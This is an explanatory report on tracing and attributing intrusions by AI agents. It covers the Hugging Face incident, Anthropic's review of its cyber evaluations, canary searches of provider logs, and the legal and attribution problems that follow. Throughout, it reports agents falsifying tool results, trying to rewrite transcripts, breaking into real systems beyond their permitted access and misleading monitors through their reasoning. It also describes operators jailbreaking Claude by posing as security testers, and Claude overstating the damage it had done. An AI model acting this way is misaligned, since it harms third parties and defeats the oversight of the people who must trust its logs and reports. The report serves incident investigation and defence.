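More seriously, agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI meant only that agents had not changed entries after the system recorded them. A hash chain would not have helped, because it would have preserved the falsified results.

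Agents also tried to rewrite past entries. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that the team did not see any agent succeed in editing the original transcripts. The contents of the message board are less certain, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but can't exclude it. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board's contents elsewhere before 19 July, METR could have checked whether the older messages had changed.

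METR also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. The investigators also worried that the model's interpretations of the agents in the transcripts were too charitable.

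The terms of the investigation also let OpenAI choose the dates it covered and remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. The agreed scope excluded how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the only account of the missed alerts is OpenAI's own.

### Logs that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April.

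In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The three incidents involved six runs in total. In the most serious one, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

Anthropic had been storing evidence of these break-ins for up to three months, and found it within about a day once somebody looked. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

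The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. During those runs, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a fourth break-in, which Anthropic dates to January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Software first selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

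The second result is much stronger evidence that no other incidents occurred, because the search covered far more records and rediscovered all four known cases. When a provider tells a victim that it found nothing, the victim should ask which records the provider searched and whether the same method finds incidents the provider already knows about.

Both companies have since expanded their monitoring. OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of its staff's coding agents, not of models in research tests. It now aims to monitor every model connected to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate in hindsight. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious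 ones investigated in more depth.

### Does the reasoning in a log explain the action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can appear to admit wrongdoing or excuse it. In July, Anthropic used Claude's written reasoning to explain that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation.

Anthropic later withdrew at least the strong form of that explanation. It now says it should not have made such firm claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The clearest reason for the change is an experiment on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated.

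Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, then restarted the model from various points. If the belief in a simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the model less likely to continue. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

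The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. The assumption in the log therefore seems to have influenced what the model did.

This kind of experiment requires access to the model. METR could not run it on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had cut off access after the incident. METR's findings on motives therefore depend on what the agents wrote. These findings are probably broadly right, since hundreds of agents gave similar reasons and acted consistently with them, but nobody has tested whether those reasons caused the attack.

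A model's reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A report on an intrusion should therefore describe the agent's actions first, and quote its reasoning as something the model wrote rather than as an established cause of those actions.

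### Who can safely keep the logs?

A complete log of an attack is dangerous to hold because it may contain working passwords, stolen data and instructions that another attacker could reuse. Hugging Face analysed its logs on its own computers, so it did not send any of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, to another company.

Ordinary customers' logs are sensitive too, because people give models private documents, source code and business plans. Keeping every session for years may help investigators, but it also exposes more of this data if someone breaks into the provider's systems.

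A hash chain can reduce this conflict if the software hashes each entry separately with its own random value and builds the chain from those hashes. The provider can then delete an entry's contents and random value but keep its hash. Anyone with the chain's final value can still verify the remaining entries, but nobody can recover the deleted one.

### How long the records last

Some providers offer business customers zero retention, which means they don't store prompts or outputs after answering a request. Others delete them after a fixed period. If the provider in the firm's case deletes sessions after 30 days and the firm discovers the break-in after 45, the transcript will be gone unless the provider kept it for another reason. Billing records may survive, but they would show only that an account used a model at a certain time.

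An operator who runs an open-weight model decides whether any log of the session exists. Investigators may still recover one from a seized or abandoned machine, as Hugging Face did from the sandbox, but they can't count on it.

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, law enforcement or the operation of critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

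These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a general coding assistant or an attacker's home-made agent will not normally count as high-risk.

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to document and report serious incidents. The duty doesn't require them to keep a transcript of every session, and they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The Act also largely exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that exemption may cover some of the runs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

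Keeping records for six months would not always be enough. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so it would have had no transcript to find if it had deleted its test records after six months. The law currently gives the firm little assurance that a transcript exists. Whether one exists depends mainly on the provider's own policy, the settings the customer chose and how soon somebody asks the provider to preserve its records.

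## Matching an intrusion to a provider's account

Even if a provider still has the session behind the attack on the firm, somebody has to find it among the sessions of every other customer who was using the same models. A watermark helps with this only if it carries an account identifier, because otherwise the provider puts the same watermark in every customer's text.

Only the provider's records link a session to an account, and the provider can't find the session without something to search for. Chocron and colleagues therefore use canaries, which send a signal from the investigator, through the agent, into the provider's log, in the opposite direction from a watermark.

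### How the search works

Their protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised party, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a canary in material that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent reads the canary and sets a short window around that time, to allow for delays and differences between clocks.
3. It sends the canary and the window to each participating provider, which searches what its models received in every session active during the window.
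4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can then act on them itself, for example by suspending an account, or return the list for investigation.

Suppose the attacker's agent returns to the firm's website at 14:02 and opens a page that lists a file called `backup-7f3a9c51.zip`. Nobody else has ever used that name. The harness sends the page to the model, and the provider later finds the name in one session between 14:00 and 14:04.

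If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the investigator can easily get it to read the canary by contacting it. But an agent that breaks into computers chooses its own route, so the investigator has to guess where it will go next. If it is working through a company's servers in order, the investigator can put the canary on one it hasn't reached. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

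The investigator also needs an alert that records when the agent opens the file. Companies already sell decoys that raise such alerts, and Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) announces a version aimed at AI agents. The defender learns from an alert that an agent is present and when it read the decoy, but only the provider can connect that event to an account.

### Exact strings and meanings

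An exact-string canary is a sequence of characters that the provider can find by matching text, such as a random identifier, a reference code or an invented filename. Chocron and colleagues also count as a canary any stretch of the agent's input that is long enough to be unique within the window, so an ordinary web page can contain a usable canary that nobody planted.

Exact strings can disappear even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Some harnesses summarise a page or strip parts of it before the model sees it. Speech recognition can incorrectly transcribe a code that someone reads out over the phone. Long-running agents often replace earlier material with a summary.

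A meaning-based canary is a property that remains when the wording changes, such as the purpose of a web page or the mood of a caller. The provider detects these properties with a classifier, a small model trained to estimate whether each one is present in a session.

One such property alone can't identify a session, because many customers' agents talk to angry callers. The investigator therefore lists many properties, secretly picks k of them at random and works all k into the material. A session matches if the classifier detects at least m of the k.

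Suppose the list contains 28 kinds of web page, and the investigator picks local business, hobby site, charity campaign, photo gallery and library catalogue. If m is 4, a session matches when the classifier detects at least four of the five. There are 98,280 ways to pick five items from 28, so a combination can be distinctive even when each kind of page is common. Raising m reduces false matches but makes it easier to miss the right session.

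### Three sets of experiments

Chocron and colleagues tested both kinds of canary on agents that talk with people, agents that collect web pages and agents that attack websites. For the conversations, they generated 200,000 exchanges and used 30 writing habits as the properties. They took the web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

The attack agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. It attempted fifteen web security challenges. In each, it had to exploit a flaw in a purpose-built website to recover hidden text. Each attempt counted as one session.

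When the operator did not interfere, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a challenge website's responses. The test harness passed those responses to the model unchanged, which made the identifiers easier to find. The researchers also ran web pages containing planted strings through common text-extraction tools. In the eight best of 30 placements, simple tools kept nearly all the strings. Extraction by a language model lost more of them, but strings in each of those eight placements still survived over 60% of the time.

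In the meaning-based test on the attack agent, a language model rewrote each challenge's front page to show the chosen properties while keeping the forms and links intact. With k = 5 and m = 4, the search recovered 96.4% of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 3.6% of the unmarked ones. Recovery fell when software rewrote the pages before they reached the agent's model.

Both figures come from small samples. The search found 27 of 28 marked sessions, so the true recovery rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. The false-positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions, so one false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%.

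The test's design may also have inflated the results. The researchers chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing its performance on those same 150 sessions. They also rejected any rewritten page in which the classifier detected none of the planted properties, which removed some of the hardest cases.

The marked pages were also longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not control for length. A longer page gives the classifier more text to work with, so length may account for part of the 96.4%. Padding the unmarked pages with neutral text to the same length would have shown how much.

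The unmarked sessions were attempts at the same fifteen challenges. Most of a real provider's traffic is other work, such as office tasks and ordinary programming, and it might match more or less often.

### Why 3.6% produces a long list

Suppose a provider had 20,000 unrelated sessions in the window. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, about 720 would match by chance. If the attacker's session was also there, it would probably match too, but a match picked at random would have only about a one in 750 chance of being the right one. If the actual false-positive rate were 1%, there would be about 200 false matches, and at 8% there would be about 1,600.

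A provider whose models weren't used in the attack would also return about 720 candidates, so the firm couldn't treat a list of candidates as evidence that the agent had used that provider.

Stricter rules shorten the list, usually at the cost of missing more marked sessions:

| Setting | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
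| Attacks on websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 720 |
| Attacks on websites | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 360 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 2,120 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 46 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 40 |

If the agent returned, planting a second canary with different properties could narrow the list of candidates. If false matches occurred independently, about 26 of the 720 unrelated candidates would also match the second canary, and about one of those would match a third.

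The 28 properties are unlikely to be independent. In the attack tests, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of them in an unmarked session. If each property occurred independently at that rate, about 1% of unmarked sessions would contain at least four of a given five. The measured rate was more than three times as high, probably because some sessions contain many properties at once. Those sessions would tend to match whichever set the investigator chose.

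The provider can narrow the list faster by looking for sessions that mention the firm's website and comparing their tool calls with the times and contents of the 400 requests. Its abuse team could do this for 720 sessions, but the provider should not suspend 720 accounts based on the first search alone.

A search for a unique random string, unlike a search by meaning, should return the right session or nothing. The random identifiers in these experiments have 122 random bits, so the chance that any of 20,000 unrelated sessions would contain a particular one by accident is about 4 in 10³³. The firm could also send the string to ten providers with almost no added risk of a chance match, whereas ten meaning-based searches might produce ten long lists.

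An exact match can still mislead if, for example, another customer's agent visited the same page or one of the firm's own staff pasted it into a chatbot. The firm can avoid most such confusion by generating a new string for each visit, as Chocron and colleagues did for each session in their attack tests.

### When the search can't work

The protocol depends on the provider keeping the text of each session, linking it to an account and searching it honestly. A model provider with zero retention would have no session text to search, much as Proton VPN, a service that hides its customers' network addresses, has no connection logs. According to CyberInsider, Proton VPN has received 458 legally binding orders since 2017, all to identify who was connected to a particular server at a particular time. None led to the disclosure of a user's information, because the company doesn't keep the logs it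 would need to answer.

It may not be enough to search customers' accounts. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents belonged to the provider, so such a search would have missed them. If the operator used a model through a reseller, the provider's log might lead only to the reseller, which would have to search its own records.

The protocol doesn't cover an agent that runs on a self-hosted model. Thinkst considers it almost certain that real attackers will use models without guard rails, the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The protocol might still cover these attackers, because companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open-weight models to customers with accounts. Chocron and colleagues argue that even skilled attackers use hosted models because they are convenient and capable, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against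 about thirty targets. But known cases can't show how common hosted models are among attackers, because attacks with self-hosted models are harder to trace and so less likely to be among those cases.

The firm's most immediate problem is that the agent has gone. The firm can plant canaries in case the attacker returns, but it can't add one to pages the agent has already read.

The attacked firm's server could have given the agent a unique value during the attack, since websites often generate a new session cookie, request number or error code for each visitor. If the firm can recover one of these values and the harness passed it to the model, a provider can search for it as an exact string. The web server log may not have recorded the value, so the firm should check its application logs too.

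A provider could also search its models' output for a long, distinctive passage of the 1,200-token script. The protocol searches only what models received, but it assumes that the provider logs what they wrote too. The search would have to cover a period well before the break-in, since the script may be older than the attack. The provider should also check which session produced the passage first, because a later session might belong to another victim who asked a model to explain the same script.

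### Who may ask for the search

Chocron and colleagues propose that a victim firm report the attack to an authority that the provider recognises. The authority, rather than the firm, would then query the provider. The provider would authenticate each request, check that it had a legitimate basis, limit how many the authority could make and keep a record for audit. It would also keep the request secret from the operator.

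Current disclosure rules fit this arrangement badly because they are generally written for cases where the police already know which account they want. With a canary, the police have a piece of text and a time, and they are trying to find the account. OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for prompts and replies, and the request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Microsoft makes the same division between a subpoena and a warrant.

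Investigators have nevertheless used text to find an account at least once. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a US investigation into child abuse websites in which a site administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government then obtained a warrant for the account in which that text appeared, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet of data.

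The exact wording served the same purpose as an exact-string canary, although the investigators had not planted it. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely, because the warrant was limited to an account with one specific prompt and two long, specific replies. The case suggests OpenAI can search for text across accounts, but the company has not disclosed how far back it can search or how much work that takes.

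A firm that sues without police help has a harder task. OpenAI (2026) accepts subpoenas in US civil cases but asks for information that identifies the account, such as an email address. The firm may have only a network address, which OpenAI warns may not be enough on its own.

### Preserving the records in time

US police can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. OpenAI warns that it may not keep the records without such a request. But Anthropic describes preservation requests as covering data "associated with an account", and the firm doesn't know the account. The police would have to persuade the provider either to preserve every session in the window or to run the search immediately and preserve only the match.

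Police in other countries may need even longer. OpenAI accepts some foreign orders directly but requires other requests to go through treaties between governments. Its Irish company handles users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The provider may delete the session before the right request arrives.

OpenAI normally notifies a user before it discloses their data, and Anthropic has a similar policy. Notice lets an innocent customer object, but it could also warn an attacker whose agent is still active. To keep the request secret, the police would need a legal order prohibiting notice, unless the case fell under one of the companies' exceptions, such as an emergency.

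### What providers now disclose

Requests for AI users' data are still few, but the number is growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 from governments in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. It received 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and 146 of those asked for content such as prompts and replies.

Companies don't grant every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for other information. In the same period, Anthropic answered both requests it received for content and provided data for 7 of 20 requests for other information.

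These totals don't show how many requests concerned intrusions or asked the company to identify an unknown user. They are far smaller than the number of accounts providers act against on their own. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. A provider that confirmed a canary match could ban the account without telling the police whose it was. That would interrupt the attacks made through that account, but the firm would still not know who was behind them.

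### Everyone else in the search window

A reverse search starts with an event or a piece of text and works back to an unknown person. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports concerns that reverse searches involving AI could expose especially sensitive information, because people have long conversations with chatbots. Agents may also have access to their users' email, browsing history and passwords.

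US courts have mainly considered reverse searches of location data and search terms. A geofence warrant asks a company which phones were near a place at a certain time. In *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that when police obtain location records this way, they carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the Court left open whether the warrant in the case was valid, and suggests that the decision may also affect warrants for search terms.

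Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a separate US law, the Stored Communications Act, already requires a warrant for prompts and models' replies. She also urges AI companies to refuse overly broad reverse warrants. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, a type of reverse warrant, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

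Exact strings have a clear legal advantage. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie thought courts would favour precise demands for AI chats over warrants for common search terms or large areas. *When Queries Become Clues*, a law review article, similarly argues that warrants for search terms can be lawful if they specify the times, places and terms. A request for a random string within a four-minute window would meet that standard far more easily than a request for every session that resembled four of five kinds of web page.

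The meaning-based search is also more intrusive. Even if the provider keeps the search in-house, its staff may have to read parts of hundreds of innocent customers' sessions to find the right one. If it gave the police the list of matches instead, all those customers would become leads in a criminal investigation.

Searching for a precise canary string can still do harm, depending on where somebody planted it. A government could put the same string on a page about a protest and ask providers for every account whose agent had read it. The search would accurately identify those accounts, but their owners would have done nothing wrong. A provider should therefore ask where the canary was, who else could have read it and what evidence connects its reader to an attack.

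The best request for the firm would be a warrant that states one value the firm's server generated for the attacker, the minutes in which the agent received it, and the log entries that link that visit to the break-in. The warrant should cover only data from a session that contains the value, so that the provider discloses nothing about any other customer if there is no match.

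## From an account to the people responsible

Suppose the firm's warrant succeeds. The provider finds the session, and the account belongs to a small design studio in another city. The studio's owner says nobody there has ever attacked a website. That may be true. Account records show who opened an account and who pays for it, but not who was using it during the attack.

### Who was using the account?

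Someone may have stolen the studio's access key, the string of characters that lets software use the account. The owner may also have sold access, shared it or set an agent to do honest work that went wrong. If the account were in a stranger's name, the name might be false. Each explanation calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the key or password | Sudden changes in network address, hours, harness or type of task; an earlier break-in at the studio | The owner may have staged the changes |
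| The owner resold access | Many unrelated kinds of work under one account; payments from buyers | The owner may not know which buyer made which request |
| Several people share the account | Separate keys for each person; the studio's own login records | If everyone uses one key, the provider can't tell them apart |
| Someone opened the account under a false name | Payment details, phone number, identity documents, network addresses at sign-up | The card or documents may be stolen |
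| Someone hijacked the agent | The page, message or file the model read just before its behaviour changed | The operator controls the harness and could have inserted the text |
| Nobody intended harm | The operator's instructions, the permissions they gave, test plans, earlier warnings | An attacker may have written an innocent purpose into the instructions |

Suppose the studio normally uses its key during office hours, from one address, to write website text. On the day of the attack, the office's usual requests continued, but others came from a rented server abroad, through a harness the studio had never used. This pattern suggests that the key had a second user.

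Investigators would then ask the hosting company who rented the server. Its records might lead to a payment card, and the card to a bank that had checked its customer's identity. Each company may require its own legal order, possibly in a different country. An identity check at the AI provider would help less, because it is good evidence of who opened the account, but a thief who uses the key a year later never goes through the check.

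If the agent was hijacked, the session log might show it comparing printer prices until it read a web page with hidden instructions. Investigators would then look for whoever controlled that page. They should also compare the logged page with the website's own records to rule out that the operator inserted the instructions.

### Anthropic's attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity of a set of accounts to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government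 agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic could see much of what the attackers did with Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a system to attacking it, while Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen information and not just explaining things.

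The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. An investigator who found only one of these sessions might have mistaken the account holder for an honest tester. The quickest way to check such a claim is to ask the target whether it ordered a test.

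Claude's own reports could have overstated the damage, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic also could not see any work the group did with other companies' models.

None of this links the group to China. The full report gives no evidence for the attribution and does not mention how many accounts the group had, whose names were on them or how the group paid. Anthropic's shorter summary states only that the company has "high confidence" in its conclusion. The label GTG-1002 refers to a cluster of activity and does not identify anyone either. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 such labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

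CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gives some of the reasons. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Its targets also matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

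The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, depending on what overlapped. A server that only one group has ever controlled is a good lead, but thousands of unrelated people may share a commercial VPN's address. Klein did not say what overlapped. The working hours are weaker evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and an attacker can choose when to work. Together, the reasons make a plausible case, but outsiders can't check it.

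Outside researchers mostly complained about a different gap, the report's lack of technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in Britain, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' tools and network addresses. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that other organisations need these to find out whether the same attackers have hit them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

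Publishing the indicators would have helped other victims and might have let researchers compare the infrastructure with that of known groups. But most of what Easterly asked for would show how the attack worked rather than who ordered it. To check the link to China, outsiders would need the infrastructure evidence and the registration and payment records behind the accounts.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could use a private one. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be noticed, perhaps as a message to Washington. They may instead have wanted the most capable tool. Someone who wanted China to be blamed could also have chosen the American model, and the published evidence does not rule that out.

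### One model with five groups' profiles

Overlapping behaviour is harder to interpret if an AI agent can copy another group's habits. *Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026, tested whether an agent could do this. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled, usually state-backed hacking group that runs long campaigns against chosen targets.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five hacking groups. APT28, APT29 and APT44 belong to Russian intelligence services, APT41 is Chinese and Lazarus Group is North Korean. The researchers based the agent's instructions for each group on that group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them. In each run, the agent attacked a practice network for about five and a half hours while another AI agent, which had started half an hour earlier, defended it. The five groups, two networks and two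 defending models gave 20 runs.

All ten attacks on the first network, modelled on a company, succeeded and took over between 2 and 12 machines. The ten attacks on the second, a military exercise, mostly got no further than its outer edge, because strict barriers separated its parts. The researchers then checked how many of the techniques each agent had used on the company network were in its assigned profile:

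| Assigned group | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The researchers argue from this that anyone with a suitable model and harness could plausibly pass for a state's hackers, and that identifying attackers by their techniques is ceasing to work.

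The percentages don't support so strong a claim, because they measure how much of the agent's behaviour fitted the profile, not how much of the profile the agent reproduced. Across the runs, agents used only 4–34% of the relevant techniques in their profiles. None got in through a targeted phishing email, wrote custom malware, encrypted its control channel or tried to destroy forensic evidence, although several of the real groups are known for such methods.

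The percentages also compare each agent only with its own profile. If the 41 techniques of the "APT29" agent fitted APT28's profile just as well, an analyst would have no reason to blame APT29 rather than APT28. All 20 runs used a profile, so there is no figure for how well an agent without one would have matched by chance.

The experiment tested deliberate imitation, because the instructions contained the profiles. It suggests that a false flag, an attack designed to look like someone else's, now takes less skill. It gives no evidence that investigators would mistake an ordinary criminal's agent for APT29 if the agent had not been told to imitate the group.

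Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which builds the agent framework used in the experiments, so a finding that its agents can pass for an intelligence service is also good publicity for the company. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one attacking model and relied mainly on one harness. A preliminary test in a different harness gave similar results for APT28 and APT29.

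The paper's other main result, that the agents behaved too generically to tell the groups apart, is more convincing. All 20 runs began with the same three techniques: scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, the agent took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool for managing their computers, though none of the profiles had told it to. Such generic behaviour is a different problem from convincing impersonation. An analyst who sees this pattern should suspect an AI agent with common tools and not name a group.

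### What else investigators use

An attacker's techniques could mislead investigators even before AI agents could copy them. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a destructive attack on Ukrainian government systems in January 2022. The attackers left messages meant to make them look Polish. Security companies agreed that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible, but several connected the attack with Sandworm, a GRU unit also called APT44. In September 2024, US prosecutors unsealed charges against five members of a different GRU unit, Unit 29155.

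Adamov and Carlsson gave eight classifiers the attack's techniques and technical traces. Five attributed the attack to Sandworm, two of them with scores above 90%, and only three attributed it to the group linked to Unit 29155. ChatGPT also attributed it to Sandworm, with a likelihood of 80%, but the likelihoods it gave five rival groups added up to 330%.

Techniques are only one of eight kinds of evidence the two researchers list. The others include reused servers, similarities in code, informants and attackers' mistakes. In this case, one of the addresses that supplied WhisperGate's files also held SaintBot, a malicious program already associated with the Unit 29155 group.

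An agent with a copied profile would not have the real group's servers, unpublished code or bank accounts. If it ran on a hosted model, the provider would also have new evidence to examine, including an account, a payment method and network addresses. *Synthetic APTs* is a good reason to give technique less weight, but "collapse" is too strong where such evidence exists. The warning applies more strongly to attackers who run their own models on freshly rented servers, since they may leave investigators with little besides technique.

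### When the source is known but fault is not

OpenAI acknowledged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own, so nobody disputes whose they were. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, Hugging Face's cofounder had already suspected a leading AI lab and believed there was no malicious intent. OpenAI's acknowledgment and the cofounder's belief about intent don't settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

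California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened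 its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

This case needs different evidence from that used to trace the attack. Shared credentials and the name of an internal server helped connect the agents to OpenAI, but they don't show what its staff knew beforehand. The message-board alert that staff dismissed on 27 June bears directly on whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack, though it would not have helped Hugging Face find the source.

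OpenAI holds much of this evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

Proving intent would be a further obstacle in a criminal case. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a person who knowingly broke in this way would clearly be committing a crime, but finds the question more complex when an agent acts on its own. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise the same question in *AI Gone Rogue* about the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

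Schneier asks why OpenAI faces no charges under that law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if not the damage. In OpenAI's case, nobody seems to have intended even the access. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, sees a possible gap in UK law as well, and asks whether releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

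Civil law can hold people liable for carelessness as well as intentional harm. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule narrow but targeted. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else shares the fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A plaintiff claiming negligence must also prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and that breaching it caused the damage, as an analysis for the California Legislature explains.

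Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro takes a harder line in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, arguing that a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with fewer constraints and fails to contain it has made three decisions and is accountable for all of them. The first two are clearly decisions, but the failure to contain the system may be an honest mistake or a risk that managers knew about and accepted, and a court would want to know which.

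The same distinction could matter to the design studio. If its owner had permission to test a client's website but typed the firm's address by mistake, the session log would correctly identify the owner and help show that they meant no harm. The firm might still be able to sue for the damage.

### What a court would ask of a watermark or a log

Anthropic could publish its attribution without proving it to a judge. In court, a civil claim usually has to be more likely true than not, and a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. US federal judges also decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, they can consider whether anyone has tested the method and what its known or potential error rate is.

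The relevant figure for the firm's script is the detector's false-positive rate on short human-written programs, measured at a threshold set before the test.

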